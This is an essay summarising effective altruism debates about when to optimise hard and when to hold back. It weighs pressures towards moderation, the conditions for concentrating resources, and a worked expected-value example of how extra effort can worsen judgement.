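Advice to moderate helps only people who are overdoing it. One of Karnofsky's readers argued that most altruists already face stronger pressure towards moderation than towards extremes. They want other people to like them, most of them grew up with common-sense morality, and they enjoy ordinary pleasures and family life. Their communities don't want to seem strange to outsiders. They may also fear unusual mistakes, which feel less excusable than common ones. The reader could think of only a few pressures towards extremes, such as wanting to seem hardcore. Effective altruism also attracts people who follow arguments wherever they lead, though the reader guessed that this effect was weakening as the movement grew.

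The reader also thought confusion about what is good might protect effective altruists from the dangers Karnofsky described. People who aren't sure what to maximise have good reason to hedge, try several approaches and avoid alienating anyone who might help them find out.

Nobody has measured these pressures, so it is hard to say which are stronger overall, and they may affect people differently. If nine people in ten give too little thought to which charity they support and the tenth is ready to sacrifice everything to a calculation, a general call for moderation will make most of them worse. Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoided the dangers, so his argument is better read as a warning about the few who stop being moderate.

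### When to search hard and when to hold back

Cotton-Barratt recommends optimising hard when the purpose is very clear, when you don't know how much the options differ, or when you are using the search to generate ideas and are free to reject the winner. Gavin and Jan think that putting everything into the top option works when you control only a small part of the total resources, the estimates aren't changing quickly and you already know what the options are. Global health meets these conditions fairly well. Gavin and Jan contrast it with national COVID-19 policy, where they think success came from many measures working together and no single policy was ten times as good as the next.

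*A simple argument for trying less hard* claims that pushing hard towards a goal makes people bend the evidence to justify it and leaves them less time to question what they are doing. The case for restraint is strongest when people can't tell whether their work does good or harm, as is often true of work on the long-term future. The post quotes Karnofsky's view that the odds of doing good in AI safety may be worse than 51 to 49.

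Suppose trying twice as hard doubles the size of a person's effect but also worsens her judgement, lowering the chance that the effect is good by 3 percentage points. Her effect starts at 100 units, good or bad. If the chance that it is good starts at 55 per cent, her expected impact falls from 10 to 8. If the chance starts at 95 per cent, her expected impact rises from 90 to 168. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely her effect was to be good to begin with.

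A reader objected that questioning your plans is itself a way of trying hard, so the advice should be to push less hard in a direction you have already chosen. That seems right, and it would also address the fear that trying less hard means caring less. Another reader suggested that a group of biased people might still judge well, as opposing lawyers can help a jury reach the truth. The post's author doubted this, because work on the long-term future gives almost no feedback on which side was right.

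The writers disagree most about what to do when one option appears to be hundreds of times better than another. Cotton-Barratt sees the possibility of such differences as a reason to optimise. One of his readers saw them as a reason for caution, because a result so sensitive to the factors in the model may be just as sensitive to the factors missing from it. Who is right probably depends on where the difference comes from. If two health programmes have been through good trials and one saved a hundred times as many lives per pound, a donor would be foolish to choose the other. But if the hundredfold difference comes only from multiplying three guesses together, she should check the guesses before moving her money.
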